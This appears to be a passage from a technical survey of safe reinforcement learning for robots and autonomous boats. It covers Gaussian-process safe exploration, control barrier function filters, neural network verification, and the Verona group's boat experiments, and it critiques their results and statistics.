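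A simulation of the table gives better evidence. In 55 runs, the GoOSE variant exceeded the limit 28 times. Safe Stochastic Explorer exceeded it twice when set to assume a small amount of random motion, and never when set to assume slightly more. With the more cautious setting, it reached the goal in 42 runs instead of 45.

### When the assumptions fail

All these certificates depend on hazards building up gradually. The example above assumed that the margin falls by at most 0.2 per metre. If it falls by 0.6 per metre at the edge of a crater, the ground becomes unsafe after 1 metre, but the algorithm will wrongly certify cells up to 3 metres away. Shinde and colleagues list landmines among the possible hazards, with danger as a function of distance from the mine. A real rover would need a sensor whose reading rises steadily as the rover approaches a mine.

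They acknowledge that their method needs some prior knowledge of the terrain, and they attribute most of the remaining violations and failures to poorly chosen Gaussian process settings. For one set of runs, they tuned these settings on dense samples of the same terrain, which an explorer would not have, and the result was too cautious. They argue that the settings need not be accurate, because conservative ones keep the robot safe, although it performs its task less well.

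If the designer assumes that the safety value can fall by 0.6 per metre instead of 0.2, a margin of 0.6 certifies cells within 1 metre instead of 3, so it covers a ninth of the area. If the robot therefore needs nine times as many measurements, an exact Gaussian process requires about 700 times (9³) as much computation.

Somebody must also identify a safe place for the robot to start. When the robot's motion is uncertain, a single safe cell may not be enough, because every cell in the starting region must have at least one move that is certain to keep the robot inside the region. The more the robot can slip, the more ground somebody may have to survey before it arrives.

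The program must also be given a model of how the robot slips. In the main continuous test, the true variance of the slip was 0.1 and the program was set to 0.1025. When the researchers made the ground more slippery, they raised the assumed variance to match, so none of the ground-robot tests covers a robot that slips much more than its designer expected. A rover crossing a side slope will also slide mostly downhill, and a model that centres its errors on the intended position won't account for this drift unless the designer has already measured it.

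### Learning how the robot moves

A robot without a good model of its own motion has to learn one, and it must stay safe while the model is still poor. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) develops a method with this aim for constrained Markov decision processes. The method has to keep the expected cost under its limit in every run from the first, whereas the Lagrangian method has to do so only once training has finished.

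The method draws a finite number of random models of the robot's motion from a Gaussian process and trims them as data come in to keep them within the range consistent with the data. It accepts a policy only if the expected cost stays below a slightly lowered limit in every model. If at least one model is close enough to the truth, the expected cost on the real robot is below the original limit. The policy must also visit states where the predictions are uncertain, so that the robot keeps learning. When no safe policy can collect enough new information, exploration ends and the method picks the best policy that meets the cost limit.

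Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the robot runs satisfies the cost limit. They also prove that learning ends after a finite number of runs with a policy close to the best one reachable through safe changes. The safety proof assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution and that there is a known bound on how far the true motion can differ from an initial model. It also assumes that at least one policy is safe under every motion this bound allows. The second proof adds conditions on the smoothness and complexity of the model.

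The proof also requires enough random models. Suppose a random model has a 1 in 10 chance of being close enough to the truth in each variable of the robot's state. With two variables, the chance is 1 in 100, and it takes 299 models to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one is close enough. With seven variables, it takes about 30 million. Long runs are also difficult, because the safety margin below the cost limit grows with the square of the run's length.

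Vignola and colleagues call their bound conservative and report that far fewer models were enough in practice. With 30 models, their method stayed within the limit throughout learning on two simulated balancing tasks, while a version that checked the cost only in the average model violated it. In these main comparisons, however, they drew a new random prediction at every time step instead of keeping whole models, a shortcut their proof does not cover. The procedure from the proof also produced no violations in a separate comparison.

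The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round a stack of tyres to a target, choosing a new command 60 times a second. The safety limit capped the kinetic energy lost in collisions but allowed light contact. Over 75 runs, repeated three times from the same kind of start, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit. The version that relied on an average estimate lost more energy in collisions.

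The physical car did learn, but the guarantee did not cover it. Gaussian processes were too slow for the car's 45 inputs, so the researchers used five neural networks instead, and they state that the theorems do not apply to this version. The car also started with 25,000 recorded steps, about seven minutes of driving, from a safe but mediocre policy. Someone would first have to obtain such a policy for a rover on unfamiliar ground. Even where the guarantee applies, it limits only the average cost over runs.

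### Hazards the robot can see

A robot needs much less statistical machinery if it can detect every hazard before it takes the next step. *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that relies on such detection and is intended for places such as forests and mines. The system combines a learned exploration policy with a safety filter that checks each move. The policy is a neural network that receives a graph of nearby positions and of the boundary between explored and unexplored ground, then chooses one of the eight neighbouring cells or stays where it is.

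The filter checks this choice against the map the robot has built so far. If the chosen cell is blocked, the filter substitutes the open cell in the closest direction. For example, if the policy chooses north and a tree is in the way, the robot goes north-east, provided the cell to the east is also open. Otherwise, it would have to cut between two obstacles. Because every step is from one open cell to another and the obstacles stay still, the robot can always drive back the way it came, so the filter needs no separate return rule.

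In training, the policy earns reward for each newly seen cell and loses 1 each time the filter overrides its action. Policies trained with this penalty generally needed fewer corrections than those trained without it. The filter stays in place after training. It was still needed then, and it made more corrections as the number of obstacles increased.

Calzolari and colleagues tested the system in 100 random simulated environments, each 50 m square with 45 round obstacles. The median run had covered 95 per cent of the map after about 605 steps. In environments with 45 per cent more obstacles, coverage still exceeded 80 per cent.

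They then ran the policy on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot in laboratory arenas with obstacles made of large LEGO blocks. In ten arenas of 4 × 5 m, median coverage passed 95 per cent after 13 steps. In ten arenas of 6 × 5 m, median coverage reached 80 per cent after 28 steps. The arenas are very small for a method meant for forests, and the researchers list real-world deployment as future work.

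The filter can only avoid hazards that its sensor detects. The robot's laser scanner will detect a block or a tree trunk, but soft mud returns much the same signal as firm ground. The filter also needs an accurate position, because if its estimate is off by one cell, it will check the wrong neighbours. In the laboratory, a motion-capture system supplied the Go1's position, and the race car relied on one too, so neither robot had to work out where it was under trees or underground.

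## A water-monitoring boat whose learned steering is checked and corrected

A walking robot that moves one cell at a time can replace a blocked cell with an open one beside it. A moving boat has momentum and drifts with the wind. Its command is a speed and a direction rather than one of nine cells, so a safety filter has to calculate how much to change it. To address this problem for the lake-sampling boat described at the start, researchers at the University of Verona use simulated collisions during training, check the trained network for forbidden commands, and put a filter between the network and the propellers.

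### A learned policy above a conventional controller

Bianchi and colleagues intended people without expert training to be able to release the boat into a reservoir and let it measure the water with very little intervention. It can navigate in shallow water, and users can add sensors for heavy metals or equipment that collects samples. Besides its positioning and obstacle sensors, it carries an accelerometer and a gyroscope.

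In the 2023 design, the policy chooses a speed and a heading, and a conventional controller calculates the thrust. The controller uses a simple model in which acceleration equals thrust minus drag, divided by mass. If a 30 kg boat meets 20 N of drag and must accelerate at 0.5 m/s², the controller sets the thrust to 30 × 0.5 + 20 = 35 N. The same controller runs during training, so the policy learns from manoeuvres that are feasible under the model. Bianchi and colleagues chose this arrangement because learning motor commands directly is difficult, partly because of hardware limits.

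They built the simulator on Unity3D, a game engine. They trained the policy with variants of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

The later version in Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, works without a map. Its policy receives 23 numbers: 15 distance readings from beams around the boat, three each for position and orientation, and the distance and direction of the target. The policy outputs a forward speed and a turn rate. A more detailed controller then predicts the boat's motion over several steps and picks the left and right thrusts that follow the command closely without wasting effort. It applies the first pair and recalculates. The simulation adds drift, sensor noise and outside disturbances.

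### Using collisions in training

The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each one. But this penalty is the same whether the policy made a rare mistake or would hit a similar rock every time, so the Verona group estimates how widespread each fault is.

In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, Marzari explains how the training program collects dangerous situations. After a collision, the program takes the state just before the impact and widens each input into an interval of fixed size, for example 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives a small region of similar states.

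The program merges two regions if, for every input, the ends of their intervals differ by no more than a threshold set by the designer. Suppose the threshold is 0.03, and the forward beam's interval is 0.03 to 0.08 in one region and 0.05 to 0.10 in another. The ends differ by 0.02, so if all the other inputs are also within the threshold, the program creates a single region in which the forward reading runs from 0.03 to 0.10. Checking every input keeps the program from mixing up a rock close on the left with a rock close on the right.

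After each collision, the program draws random states from the regions that contain the unsafe state and runs them through the current network to estimate the probability of similar unsafe behaviour. Marzari and colleagues call this estimate the violation value and subtract it as a penalty. If the network picks an unsafe action in 300 of 1,000 sampled states, the violation value is 0.3, compared with 0.02 if it does so in only 20. The policy gets a larger penalty for a fault that affects many similar situations.

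The collected regions can also serve as starting points. In a method called ε-retrain, a simulated run starts in one of these regions with probability ε and in an ordinary random state otherwise. Suppose a boat passes through a certain narrow channel in 1 per cent of ordinary runs and in 40 per cent of runs that start in a collected region. With ε = 0.25, it passes through the channel in 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 40 = 10.75 per cent of runs, almost eleven times as often as in ordinary runs alone. The program reduces ε to zero as training proceeds, so that the policy doesn't specialise in emergencies.

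Marzari supports the restarts with some theory. For Q-learning on a finite problem, he shows that restarts do not change the values that training eventually reaches, as long as it keeps visiting every combination of state and action. They only help the values in dangerous states become accurate sooner. His bound on the number of visits explains this effect but is far too large to use for planning a training run. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and 1,000 combinations, the bound requires about 200 billion visits to each combination for an error below 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence. For algorithms like PPO, he proves that an existing guarantee of steady improvement still holds with restarts, but notes that most practical algorithms do not follow the procedure behind that guarantee.

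The evidence for these methods is therefore experimental, and none of it comes from a boat on real water. In simulated navigation without a map, Marzari and colleagues compared the violation value with a fixed collision penalty and with three constrained methods, one of them Lagrangian, under a cost limit of 5. They tested both of their methods, the penalty and the restarts, over hundreds of training runs, including some on simulated locomotion and power networks. They report significantly better safety than existing methods, and faster learning.

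ε-retrain needs a simulator that can place the boat in any chosen state, and a signal that identifies collisions. It also assumes that states close to a collision are dangerous too. This is reasonable for a boat heading at a rock, but less so if another vessel hit it from behind.

For the filter study, Marzari and colleagues trained one set of policies by the Lagrangian method with a cost limit of zero, but these policies still collided occasionally. Because the measured cost can never fall below zero, the penalty weight can rise but never fall under the basic update rule in the first section. Marzari and colleagues observe that policies trained under such strict limits tend to keep the robot still.

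### Checking the trained network

A policy can do well in tests and still have a fault that no test has triggered. Marzari describes a mobile robot that generally reached its target, but formal verification found an input at which it got stuck in an endless loop of alternating movements. When the researchers added an obstacle, the sensor readings changed and the robot escaped the loop.

The check needs a rule that links inputs to outputs. In one example for the boat, three beams near a coastline give short readings, between 0.1 and 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and four others read at least 0.9. For all readings in these intervals, the network's output must never favor a left turn.

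A verification tool tests such a rule by passing whole intervals through the network, one layer at a time. For example, suppose a toy network has two inputs. The reading towards the shore, x, lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and the reading towards open water, y, lies between 0.9 and 1. One unit computes a = 2x + y and another computes b = y − x. The network turns left if a − b − 0.68 is positive.

From the two input intervals, the tool finds that a lies between 1.1 and 1.4 and b between 0.7 and 0.9. It then combines the extremes:

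lowest score for left = 1.1 − 0.9 − 0.68 = −0.48

highest score for left = 1.4 − 0.7 − 0.68 = 0.02

The highest score is positive, so this calculation does not prove that the network follows the rule. The network does follow it, because a − b equals 3x, which is never more than 0.6. The tool overestimated the score by combining the highest a, which requires y = 1, with the lowest b, which requires y = 0.9. If it splits the interval for y at 0.95 and repeats the calculation, the highest score is −0.03 in both halves, which proves that the network always follows the rule.

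The group's tool ProVe works on many such sub-intervals in parallel, but splitting takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving the interval of each of the boat's 23 inputs produces about 8.4 million boxes, and a large network may need much smaller ones. Verification is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes a very long time in the worst cases.

The answer may also be of little use, because a network that turns left in one tiny corner of the region gets the same verdict as one that turns left in half of it. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) make this objection in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, since a developer with several unsafe networks needs to know which is the least unsafe.

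*Developing safe and explainable autonomous agents* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, 2024) describes a check of 300 trained policies for steering an endoscope through a simulated colon without touching its wall, with one rule for each of four directions. Every policy trained with plain PPO broke the rule for the upward direction, as did 221 of those trained with the Lagrangian method. Only three policies satisfied all four rules. The developers could select one of those three, but if none had passed, which was a realistic possibility, a yes-or-no check would not have helped them choose.

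A developer could rank the networks by how much of the region is unsafe, but Bianchi and colleagues report that computing this exactly is #P-hard. Problems of this kind involve counting solutions, while NP-complete problems involve only deciding whether one exists. An exact count would also show whether the network can break the rule, since it can if the count is above zero.

### Sampling instead of counting

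*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) proposes ε-ProVe, an approximate method for listing all the safe parts of a region. It runs random inputs from a box through the network and uses the worst output to estimate how the network behaves in the rest of the box.

Suppose less than 99.9 per cent of a box is safe. The chance that n independent random points from the box are all safe is then below 0.999ⁿ, which is just under 1 per cent for n = 4,603. If 4,603 sampled points are all safe, the developer can therefore be 99 per cent confident that at least 99.9 per cent of the box is safe. The required number of samples is the same for two input variables as for 23, so sampling remains practical with many variables, whereas splitting every interval does not.

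If some samples are safe and others are not, the tool can divide the box and sample each part. It produces a list of boxes that are almost entirely safe and uses the remaining volume to estimate how much of the region is unsafe.

The confidence level applies to each box separately. With 100 boxes at 99 per cent each, the chance that all 100 statements are true may be as low as 37 per cent if the samples are independent. Raising the confidence to 99.99 per cent per box increases that chance to at least 99 per cent and only doubles the number of samples, to about 9,200.

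The remaining 0.1 per cent is a share of the volume of the input space, and a boat does not visit that space evenly. If the unsafe inputs are the readings typical of a jetty where the boat docks every day, the boat will encounter them far more than 0.1 per cent of the time. Marzari and colleagues describe their use of the method as conservative because they accept that it may label a safe area as unsafe, but not that it may label an unsafe area as safe. Sampling makes the second error unlikely and limits its extent, but can't rule it out.

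The check also depends on hand-written rules. For the filter study, the researchers collected collision states during training, then wrote a rule for the neighbourhood of each. Situations that never caused a collision in the simulator have no rule, so they go unchecked.

### A barrier in front of the rock

The filter uses a control barrier function, which for a single obstacle is:

h = (distance to the obstacle)² − (safety margin)²

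The value is positive outside the margin, zero at its edge and negative inside. The filter has to keep h from falling below zero. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a filter could do this by never allowing h to decrease, but this would be too restrictive. The boat could then never move closer to any obstacle. The usual condition is more permissive:

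rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The designer chooses α, a positive number. The boat may approach the rock, but it must slow down as h gets smaller and stop approaching at the edge of the margin.

Suppose a boat is 5 m from a rock, with a margin of 3 m, so h = 5² − 3² = 16. The policy commands 2 m/s straight at the rock. The squared distance shrinks at twice the distance times the speed, so h falls by 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 per second. With α = 1, h may fall by at most 16 per second, so the command violates the condition.

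The filter then finds the smallest correction that meets the condition. It minimises the sum of the squares of the changes in speed and turn rate, which a computer can do fast enough for a moving boat. Here, 2 × 5 × speed must be no more than 16, so the filter cuts the speed from 2 m/s to 1.6 m/s. If the policy had commanded 1.5 m/s, the filter would not have changed the command.

The limit tightens as the boat gets closer, from 7/8 ≈ 0.88 m/s at 4 m to 0.10 m/s at 3.1 m. If the boat always moves exactly at the limit, h falls from 16 to 5.9 after one second and to 0.8 after three, but never reaches zero. A safe set is called forward invariant if the system cannot leave it after starting inside, and the filter is meant to guarantee this property.

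The value of α determines when the boat brakes. At 2 m/s and α = 1, the filter starts to slow the boat 5.6 m from the rock, and the boat has to decelerate at about 1.3 m/s². With α = 2, it can keep its speed until it is 4.2 m away, but then has to brake at about 3 m/s². A larger α lets the boat work closer to obstacles at full speed, if its propellers can stop it in time.

In the published equations for the boat, h depends only on position, and the turn rate does not change the position directly. The smallest correction therefore leaves the turn rate unchanged. The filter can slow, stop or reverse the boat, but the policy still has to steer around the rock.

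### An unmodelled current

If a current of 0.5 m/s pushes the boat towards the rock and the filter's model does not include it, the filter still allows 1.6 m/s through the water at 5 m from the rock. The boat then approaches at 2.1 m/s, and h falls by 21 per second instead of the permitted 16. At 3 m, the filter commands a speed of zero, but the current carries the boat over the edge of the margin.

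Inside the margin, h is negative, so the condition requires the boat to back away from the rock, at a speed that increases as the boat gets closer. If the propellers can reverse, the boat stops 2.54 m from the rock, 46 cm inside the margin, where the required reverse speed reaches 0.5 m/s and cancels the current. If they cannot, the boat drifts onto the rock about six seconds after crossing the edge of the margin.

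A designer who knows that currents can reach 0.5 m/s can include this in the condition. The filter then limits the boat to 1.1 m/s at 5 m. In still water, the boat can approach no closer than about 3.5 m, so it misses half a metre of water that it could have sampled. Gusts and other random disturbances may have no fixed upper limit to include. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, warn that such disturbances can make deterministic guarantees inapplicable, and modify the barrier function to guarantee safety with a certain probability.

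Momentum causes a similar problem. The filter's equations treat the boat as reaching the commanded speed immediately, but the controller below the filter needs time to slow it down. That controller is designed to follow the corrected command within the propellers' limits, but its calculation does not include the barrier condition. If the boat takes two seconds to slow down, it will be closer to the rock than the filter calculated.

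An unexpected current may at least show up in the sensor data. Bianchi and colleagues (2024) describe a detector that learns a statistical model of a robot's normal behaviour and measures how far recent readings depart from it. They improved the detector's training method and tested the change on several datasets, including one from the group's own boats. The published filter does not use warnings from such a detector, but an operator could use them to call the boat back.

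### From unsafe inputs to a safe distance

The filter also has to take account of the unsafe regions that the check has found. Marzari and colleagues do this through the safety margin. The preprint of April 2025 gives it as:

d_safe = max(σ, ‖p − p_area‖²)

Here σ is a minimum margin that the designer sets according to the sensor's precision, p is the boat's position, and p_area is the centre of an unsafe area. In the formula as printed, the margin grows with the boat's distance from that centre. With σ = 3 m, a boat 1 m from the centre has a margin of 3 m, while a boat 10 m away has a margin of 100 m. The formula also uses a squared distance as if it were a distance.

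If the second boat is 5 m from a rock, h = 25 − 10,000 = −9,975, and the filter would command it to reverse at almost 1,000 m/s. A boat under this rule could hardly have reached its targets, so the program behind the published results probably used a different formula. A margin that grows as the boat gets closer to the unsafe area would make more sense.

Another difficulty is that p_area is a place, while the check finds regions of network inputs, most of which are beam readings. Marzari and colleagues argue that these regions apply in unfamiliar environments because they describe situations, such as nearby obstacles on the left and a coastline on the right. But such a situation has no fixed position, so the program must convert it into coordinates whenever the boat encounters it. The published equations do not show how to do this.

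The definition of the overall safe set also needs a correction. Marzari and colleagues define it as the union of the safe parts of the regions they have checked. Suppose two regions overlap, and the rule is "never turn left" in one and "never turn right" in the other. If the network turns left in a state in the overlap, it breaks the first rule but satisfies the second, so the union includes that state. The set should exclude every state that fails in any region.

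These problems concern the connection between the check and the filter. A filter that kept a fixed margin around every obstacle the beams detect would still work as in the rock example, even with no information from the check.

### Results on simulated water

Marzari and colleagues trained policies in three ways, with 15 random seeds (independent training runs) for each. Plain PPO received no information about collisions. The second version lost 0.01 of reward for each collision, and the third used the Lagrangian method with a limit of zero. They then evaluated the policies over 100 runs with and without the filter. The overview by Marzari and colleagues gives the results for the simulated boat:

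| Policy | Reached target | Collided | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 84.2% | 11.22% | 4.6% |
| PPO with filter | 87.0% | 0% | 13.0% |
| PPO with penalty | 89.7% | 0.007% | about 10% |
| PPO with penalty and filter | 96.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 84.0% | 0.001% | about 16% |
| Lagrangian PPO with filter | 94.0% | 0% | 6.0% |

(The last column is the remainder, on the assumption that a run ends in one of these three ways.)

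For plain PPO, the filter eliminated collisions, but most of the boats it kept from colliding still did not reach the target. Collisions fell by 11.2 percentage points while arrivals rose by only 2.8, so the share of unfinished runs almost tripled. The success rate varied a lot between policies, with a standard deviation of 9.75 points without the filter and 12.72 with it. Even if the test included all 15 policies, the difference in arrivals has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain may be due to chance.

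The Lagrangian policies show the opposite pattern. They hardly ever collided even without the filter, yet adding it raised arrivals by 10 points. Marzari and colleagues explain that the filter frees boats that have got stuck, sometimes in open water. The smallest-change rule would not obviously do this, because a stationary boat outside the margin already meets the barrier condition and the filter should leave it where it is. The filter would push the boat only if h were negative there, which could happen if the program had marked the place as unsafe. This is plausible, because the paper's maps of unsafe areas include places where the boat almost stops. Marzari and colleagues add that the filter cannot make up for a policy that hasn't learned to reach the target.

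The two smallest collision rates, 0.001 and 0.007, cannot be percentages of runs. If all 15 policies completed 100 runs each, a single collision would be 0.067 per cent of the total. The figures may be fractions, in which case the rates are 0.1 and 0.7 per cent.

A policy that collides in 11.22 per cent of runs has about a 7 in a million chance of completing 100 runs without a collision, so the filter clearly made plain PPO safer in this simulator. For the Lagrangian policies, zero collisions with the filter is almost no evidence of its effect, because a policy that collides in 0.1 per cent of runs has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without a collision even when unfiltered.

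A hundred clean runs are also compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 3 per cent. At 3 per cent, a boat that went out every day would hit something about once a month. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 clean runs. A simulator can easily supply that many, but the result would apply only to the currents, waves and sensor noise that the simulator includes.

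The study did not use the policies trained with violation values or ε-retrain. Those methods are meant to reduce collisions, and the filter seems to help boats that get stuck, so a combined test would show whether the filter makes fewer corrections when the policy is better trained.

### Ten runs on an indoor floor

Marzari and colleagues ran their physical test in an indoor arena with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. They chose the three best policies from the Lagrangian training and averaged the results of ten runs. Without the filter, the robot reached its target in 72.7 per cent of runs and collided in 24.9 per cent. With the filter, it reached the target in every run without a collision.

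The unfiltered figures of 72.7 and 24.9 per cent cannot be shares of ten runs, or of thirty if each policy completed ten, so the researchers must have calculated them in some other way. If the true collision rate without a filter is 24.9 per cent, an unfiltered robot would still complete ten runs without a collision about one time in 17. Ten collision-free runs with the filter are consistent with a collision rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If there were thirty such runs, the upper limit is 9.5 per cent and luck becomes a very unlikely explanation for the improvement.

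The test showed that the filter can work with real sensor readings. But a light wheeled robot can stop almost as soon as its commanded speed drops to zero, and no current pushes it towards the wall. The test also didn't use the thrust controller or the model of the hull. The group has also taken a boat into real shallow water, but with a separate policy that estimates depth.

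## Crossing shallow water with a single depth sensor

The Verona group also trained a policy for a cheaper boat whose only depth sensor points straight down. It has a 3D-printed frame, two thrusters and a Raspberry Pi 3, a small hobby computer. The boat must reach a target without running into the shore or entering water deeper than a set limit. The lake-sampling boat has a safety filter that needs distances to surrounding obstacles, but this boat has no filter and depends on its policy and a depth map it builds as it travels.

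### Updating the map with each sounding

Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues divide the water into cells and keep an estimated depth and a variance for each. A Gaussian process models the correlation k between the depths at two points, with a length scale ℓ of 3. If ℓ is in metres, each sounding changes the estimates within about 9 m of the boat, where k is above 0.01.

The program treats a sounding as a noisy measurement of every nearby cell, and the noise grows as the correlation falls. If the sensor's own error has variance s², the variance for a given cell is:

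w = s² / k²

The program then combines the sounding with the cell's old estimate, whose variance is v:

new depth = (w × old depth + v × sounding) / (v + w)

new variance = v × w / (v + w)

It then discards the sounding, so the work per sounding doesn't grow during the mission.

This shortcut makes the variance far too small. Suppose the old estimate for a cell is 3 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the boat measures 2 m of water at a point 3 m away. The sensor's error has a standard deviation of 10 cm. Then k = 0.61 and w = 0.027, so the new estimate is 2.03 m with a standard deviation of 16 cm. An exact Gaussian process would give 2.40 m with a standard deviation of 80 cm. If the boat takes ten soundings at the same point, the program's standard deviation for the cell drops to 5 cm, while the exact Gaussian process's stays at about 80 cm because repeated soundings there provide almost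 no new information about the cell.

### The confidence proxy

The policy needs to distinguish depths that the boat has measured from depths that the program has inferred. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues therefore replace the variance with a confidence proxy:

C = (sum of k over the positions already sounded) / (sum of k over all positions nearby)

In a single row of cells 3 m apart, for example, a cell has a correlation of 1 with itself and of 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01 with the next three cells on either side. Counting both sides, these correlations add up to 2.51. If the boat has sounded only one adjacent cell, C = 0.61/2.51 = 0.24. Ten more soundings in the same place leave C at 0.24, because each position counts once. Sounding the adjacent cell on the other side raises C to 0.48. The program sets C to 1 for any cell the boat has sounded.

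The proxy measures how well the soundings cover the neighbourhood, but it cannot be converted into an error in centimetres. It also does not depend on the measured depths, so it can be as high beside a boulder as over flat mud.

### Extending the slope ahead of the boat

The update also can't predict that a rising bed will keep rising, because each new estimate is an average of the old estimate and a sounding. If every cell starts at 3 m and the boat measures 2.0 m and then 1.8 m, no cell ahead can get an estimate below 1.8 m.

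The program therefore extends the slope along the boat's track. If the two soundings are 1 m apart, the depth falls by 0.2 m per metre, so the program predicts a depth of 2.0 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4 m at a point 3 m beyond the first sounding. It enters this value into the map as if the boat had measured it, but gives it a confidence below 1. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues justify these pseudo-observations on the grounds that many lakes have fairly smooth beds, so the estimates can be wrong near submerged rocks.

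### Observations, penalties and training maps

At each step, the policy receives a short history of observations. Each observation contains 15 numbers:

- the distance and direction of the target
- the boat's linear and angular acceleration
- the previous command, which consists of a forward speed and a turn rate
- the current depth
- the estimated slope of the bed ahead, behind, left and right, with a confidence value for each direction

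The boat earns 200 points for reaching the target and loses 100 if it enters an unsafe area or runs out of time. Either outcome ends the run. At every other step, the reward depends on the boat's progress towards the target, with deductions for reversing and for unsuitable depth. If the depth limit is 3 m, there is no depth penalty between 1 and 2 m, the middle third of the range. Outside that band, the penalty is meant to rise linearly to its maximum at 0 and 3 m. The formula as printed has the wrong sign on the shallow side and would reward the boat for approaching the shore, but the accompanying explanation describes a penalty on both sides.

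For training, Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues generated 120 depth maps, each 50 m square, with random shorelines and depths. They trained every policy for 5 million steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The simulator runs about 2,000 steps per second on one graphics card, so simulating 5 million steps takes about 42 minutes.

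### Results on 100 unseen maps

The test ran each model 1,000 times across 100 new maps. One comparison policy received the true slope of the bed, another had no depth map, a third estimated the slopes with a recurrent neural network, and the last used the Lagrangian version of SAC.

| Policy | Reached target | Broke depth limit | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| True slopes | 85.78% | 5.66% | 8.6% |
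| Full method | 76.26% | 12.16% | 11.6% |
| Recurrent network | 56.08% | 16.62% | 27.3% |
| No depth map | 54.52% | 10.98% | 34.5% |
| Lagrangian SAC | 23.98% | 58% | 18.0% |

(The last column is the remainder, on the assumption that every run ends in one of these three ways.)

The full method comes within 10 percentage points of a policy with perfect information about the slopes, but it breaks the depth limit in about one run in eight. At that rate, a boat sent to ten targets in succession would have a 27 per cent chance of staying within the limit throughout.

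Even the policy with the true slopes breaks the limit in one run out of 18, so a better map would not solve the whole problem. Part of the cause may be that the reward deducts 100 points both for running out of time and for entering unsafe water, although an operator would usually prefer a late boat to one that has run aground. A boat that is about to run out of time therefore gets no extra penalty for taking a dangerous shortcut.

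The policy without a map breaks the limit slightly less often than the full method, but the difference could be due to chance. It fails to finish a third of its runs, so for every 100 arrivals it breaks the limit 20 times, compared with 16 for the full method.

### Which parts of the method help

To separate the effects, Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues added the components one at a time:

| Information given to the policy | Reached target | Broke depth limit |
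|---|---|---|
| No depth map | 54.52% | 10.98% |
| Map | 62.4% | 24.07% |
| Map and extrapolation | 72.76% | 18.78% |
| Map, extrapolation and variance | 69.9% | 16.16% |
| Map, extrapolation and confidence proxy | 76.26% | 12.16% |

The map alone more than doubled violations. It also cut the share of runs that ran out of time from 34.5 to 13.5 per cent, but violations rose more than arrivals did. A likely reason is that the boat moved more decisively on slope estimates that were often wrong, with nothing to indicate which ones were reliable. Adding extrapolation then raised the success rate by 10 percentage points and reduced violations.

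Adding the variance lowered the violations from 18.78 to 16.16 per cent in Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues' table, although they write that it increased them, probably because the estimates were overconfident. The comparison between the variance and the proxy is clearer. Replacing one with the other raised the success rate by 6.4 points and lowered the violations by 4. Both changes are about four times their standard error, if the published spreads are standard deviations across the five seeds.

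### Why the method built for safety did worst

In the Lagrangian version, the depth penalty became a separate cost that training had to keep at zero. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues suggest that this constraint restricted exploration and made learning less efficient. That could explain why the boat rarely reached its target, but it explains the violations less convincingly. An overly cautious boat should run out of time, and this one entered unsafe water in 58 per cent of its runs.

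The learning algorithm is another possible explanation. SAC is *off-policy*, meaning that it learns from stored experience, much of it collected by earlier versions of the policy. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested the same Lagrangian version of SAC on other simulated tasks. It severely underestimated future costs compared with those measured over 100 runs, and often exceeded its cost limits.

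This happens because the policy looks for actions with a low estimated cost. Suppose four actions all have a true cost of 10, and the network estimates 8, 9, 11 and 12. The errors average zero, but the policy prefers the action with the estimate of 8. Training then uses this low estimate to calculate the cost of earlier states, so the error spreads. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) adds that exploration in off-policy methods usually ignores cost, which can lead the agent into dangerous areas. It cites poor results for such methods in the benchmark of OmniSafe, the software library the Verona group used for its safe-learning environment.

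The cost limit may also have contributed. The other policies can cross the outer thirds of the depth range for a small penalty, but the Lagrangian policy must avoid them altogether. If a target lies in an outer third, no route satisfies the limit, and the penalty weight λ keeps rising. Suppose λ has reached 4 and the boat is in water with a cost of 0.5 per step. It loses 2 points per step, so it would lose more in 51 more steps there than the 100 points it loses for entering unsafe water. A boat with little chance of reaching its target would then score better by entering unsafe water and ending the run. This could produce many violations, though nobody has tested whether it happened here.

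The results show that this setup failed, since its success rate was 52 points below the full method's, a gap much larger than the 20.73-point variation between seeds. Lagrangian methods may still suit boats. The same group's Lagrangian policies for the lake-sampling boat hardly ever collided in simulation, although they had distance sensors all round and used PPO, which learns only from recent experience. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, Lagrangian methods were generally the safest.

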